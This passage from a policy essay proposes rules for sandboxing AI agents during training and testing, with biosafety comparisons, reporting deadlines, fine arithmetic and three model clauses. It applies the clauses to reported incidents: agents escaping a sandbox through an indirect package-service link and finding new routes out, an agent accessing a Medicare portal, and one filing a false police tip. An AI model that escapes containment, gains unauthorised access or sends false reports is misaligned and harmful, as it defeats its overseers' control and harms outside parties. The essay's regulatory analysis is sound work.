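Biologists have long faced a similar choice. American biosafety guidelines sort laboratory work into four levels, each adding specific precautions. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and level 2 is for moderate hazards such as salmonella. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when people inhale them, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola. A level 3 laboratory has two sets of self-closing doors and air that flows inwards. At level 4, staff use sealed cabinets or wear suits with their own air supply.

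Biosafety rules prescribe the precautions for each level, but choosing a level requires judging the risk of both the microbe and the planned work. Staff must also verify a level 3 laboratory before it opens, then test it every year and after any major change. An AI rule could copy all of this but require tests much more often than once a year.

The comparison fails because a microbe, unlike an agent, doesn't look for a way out. Tuberculosis leaves a laboratory by routes that biologists understand well, so a fixed list of precautions can block them. In July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, but its agents found a new one a day after testing resumed. A microbe's hazards are also fairly stable, whereas a model can gain abilities during the training run that its level is supposed to cover. Agents are easier to deal with than microbes in one respect, since staff can usually end a run by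 stopping the program.

Staff make mistakes in both fields. In 2014, workers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent anthrax samples they wrongly believed were dead from a level 3 laboratory to less protected ones, potentially exposing dozens of colleagues. The level 3 laboratory's doors and airflow could not prevent this, because staff took the samples out themselves. Irregular's customers made a similar mistake when they believed a live connection was closed.

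A sensible rule would require a result by law and add a short list of minimum precautions that a regulator can update. Inspectors can check those precautions before an incident, and the required result still applies when an agent finds a route the list doesn't cover.

### Exceptions

Some testers, including Irregular, will ask for live access to make hacking tests realistic. A developer that decides on its own exceptions has an obvious conflict of interest, but a regulator could not rule on thousands of training environments one by one.

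A class licence, which is a general permission that anyone can use without applying if they follow its conditions, would solve much of this. One class licence might allow agents to read public pages at a low rate, through a tool that cannot submit forms. Hacking tests against real targets would need an individual licence and the target owner's written consent. The regulator should have no power to consent on the owner's behalf.

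### Proof

Requirements for outside checks have been hard to pass in American legislatures. According to CSIS, lawmakers added a third-party evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it, and the RAISE Act lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois lawmakers kept a requirement of this kind.

A developer that tests its sandboxes can provide some proof with little effort by keeping the results and showing them to an inspector on request. Visits also matter, and Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments among the possible arrangements. Unannounced visits suit network controls particularly well, because a developer could close a forgotten connection the day before an announced one.

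### Reporting deadlines

The starting point of a reporting deadline can matter more than its length. Anthropic's first review missed a separate batch of transcripts, according to SecurityWeek, and the company disclosed the January break-in only in September. A 72-hour limit that began at discovery would have made no difference for most of that time, and it could even give companies a reason not to look for incidents.

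The rule could instead require developers to search the records of every run within, say, 30 days. If they don't, the clock would start on the day a proper search would have found the incident.

Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that after the false police tip became public, a spokesman for the Federal Trade Commission wrote that AI companies must "immediately disclose" incidents and that this was "not optional". "Immediately" is not a clear deadline for staff, so a binding rule needs a specific time limit. It also needs to specify where companies should send the notice. OpenAI sent its first notice about the Medicare portal to a low-level public email inbox, and HeadTopics reports that Australia's planned national standards would set a proper way to notify the government.

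### Penalties

The invented figures from the calculation about developers' costs also show how large a fine would have to be. A sandbox costing $3 million a year lowered the yearly chance of a break-in by ten percentage points, and each break-in cost the developer $20 million. If F is the fine for each break-in and the authorities always find out, the sandbox pays for itself when

0.10 × ($20 million + F) ≥ $3 million

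so F must be at least $10 million. If half of all break-ins stay hidden and cost the developer nothing, the condition becomes

0.10 × 0.5 × ($20 million + F) ≥ $3 million

and F rises to $40 million. Both figures are well above the maximum fines in California's and New York's laws.

Penalizing developers for an open connection, whether or not an agent uses it, would need smaller fines because inspectors could find many more violations. The law would also have to define a single violation. If a developer puts 4,000 runs through one misconfigured sandbox, a fine of $1 million per violation might total $1 million or $4 billion. Counting each faulty set-up once, with an increase for every day staff knew about it, would be fairer than counting every run or ignoring how long the fault lasted. Developers that report promptly should pay less, and those that conceal an incident should pay much more.

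### Three model clauses

The clauses below are illustrations, with the definitions left out. "Operator" means whoever trains or tests the agent.

> **Illustration 1: isolation by default, with licensed exceptions**
>
> (a) An operator must prevent an AI agent from exchanging data with outside systems, directly or through another service.
>
> (b) The operator must test the sandbox before the first run and after every change, and must stop a run automatically on a serious alert.
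>
> (c) The regulator may license exceptions. A licence must list the destinations, the permitted actions and an end date.

> **Illustration 2: reasonable steps**
>
> An operator, and anyone who supplies the environment in which an AI agent runs, must take reasonable steps to prevent the agent from gaining unauthorised access to other people's systems. What is reasonable depends on what they knew about the agent and on the precautions available.

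> **Illustration 3: reporting only**
>
> An operator must tell the regulator and the owner of an outside system within 72 hours of learning that an AI agent has used the system in a way that the operator or the owner did not permit, or has sent it false information.

### The clauses against four cases

The isolation clause would have forbidden the set-up in the Hugging Face case, because paragraph (a) covers indirect connections such as the one through OpenAI's package service. OpenAI would have needed either a mirror with no outside link or a licence, though a carelessly written licence could have allowed the same indirect connection.

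The reasonable-steps clause would have mattered later, in early July. OpenAI would have had trouble defending its decision to restart the tests so quickly, so it might well have paused for longer. Under the reporting clause, OpenAI would have owed a report around the end of May, when one of its teams saw that agents had got online. Officials would have had about six weeks to ask questions, but they would have had no power to stop the tests.

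The isolation clause works best on the misconfigured outside tests. Nobody had a licence for the connection, and the test in paragraph (b) would probably have found the connection before any model ran. The reasonable-steps clause would probably have led to the same check, because the check takes almost no effort and the clause binds Irregular as well as its customers. Reporting would have changed little, because Anthropic identified its three July cases on 24 July and contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, which is already close to a 72-hour deadline.

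All three clauses apply to the Medicare portal only if OpenAI was training or testing the agent. Press accounts describe a research task, which could have been ordinary internal work instead. If the clauses did apply, the isolation clause would have forbidden the access unless OpenAI held a licence to read public pages. That licence would have to require the agent to stop when a site refuses a request. Whether OpenAI would have breached the reasonable-steps clause is uncertain, since the files may have needed no login and OpenAI could argue that nothing "unauthorised" took place. Under the reporting clause, Canberra would have learned of the access in August, some weeks sooner than it did.

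For the false police tip, the isolation clause would have kept the agent off the live site, and a licence limited to reading would still have stopped it from submitting the form. The reasonable-steps clause would not have covered the tip at all, because the police website accepts tips from anyone and the agent therefore gained no unauthorised access. Adding "or from sending them false information" would fix the clause. Criminal law has a similar gap. According to Geo News, Pennsylvania's offence of giving false reports to the police applies to "a person" who knows that the report is baseless.

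Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, so a report would have been due on 1 October. The police learned of the tip in the week ending 9 October.

| Case | Isolation by default | Reasonable steps | Reporting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face escape | Set-up forbidden | Earlier fix likely, in early July | Disclosure from late May; earlier fix possible |
| Misconfigured outside tests | Set-up forbidden | Earlier fix likely | Disclosure only, hardly sooner |
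| Medicare portal, if part of training or a test | Set-up forbidden, unless licensed for reading | Uncertain | Disclosure only, weeks sooner |
| False police tip | Set-up forbidden | No effect as drafted | Disclosure only, days sooner |

The isolation clause looks effective partly because the table counts only incidents, and not the legitimate work the clause would have delayed or stopped, such as university research on browsing agents. It is also easy to write a clause that fits known incidents, and the next incident may be different.

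The isolation clause would be the hardest to pass. CSIS finds that the state bills that regulate most heavily have failed, while moderate ones that resemble the industry's own practice have become law. The reporting clause is the most likely to pass, since OpenAI and Anthropic already support a duty to report. A legislature could apply the reporting and reasonable-steps clauses to everyone, amend the reasonable-steps clause to cover false information, and require isolation only for models that are good at hacking or whose hacking ability nobody has measured.

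### Evasion

A company could move the work abroad. Large training runs are hard to relocate because they depend on data centres, but a hacking test needs only a few machines and can move in a day. Semafor notes that Irregular has offices in Israel and the United States. A country can respond by requiring anyone who sells a model there to show that all of the company's training and testing met the standard, wherever it took place. The requirement should cover models the company never sells, because an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Inspectors would need help from foreign regulators to check any of this, and a developer with no customers in the country could ignore the rule.

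Relabelling training as deployment is an easier way to evade the rule. A developer could give an unfinished agent to a few hundred contractors, call this deployment, let the agent use live websites, and then train the next version on the records. The law can prevent this by counting any run whose results the developer uses to change or score a model as training or testing, whatever the developer calls it.

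Taken literally, though, that definition would also cover a customer who asks an agent to book a train ticket, if the developer later trains on the record. So the definition needs an exception for tasks that customers set for their own purposes. The exception would not cover contractors whom the developer pays.

Developers can stay under any size threshold by splitting a system or a company into smaller parts. Four models trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations each would use 1.2 × 10²⁶ in total, but none would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶, even if they worked as a team. A company could also move its riskiest tests to a small subsidiary with little revenue. California already addresses this by adding up the revenue of affiliated companies, and a regulator could add up computing power in the same way for models that are meant to work together. Splitting would not avoid a duty triggered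 by the use of tools, because that duty has no size threshold. For the stricter tier, the regulator should measure the hacking ability of models in groups as large as any the developer intends to run.
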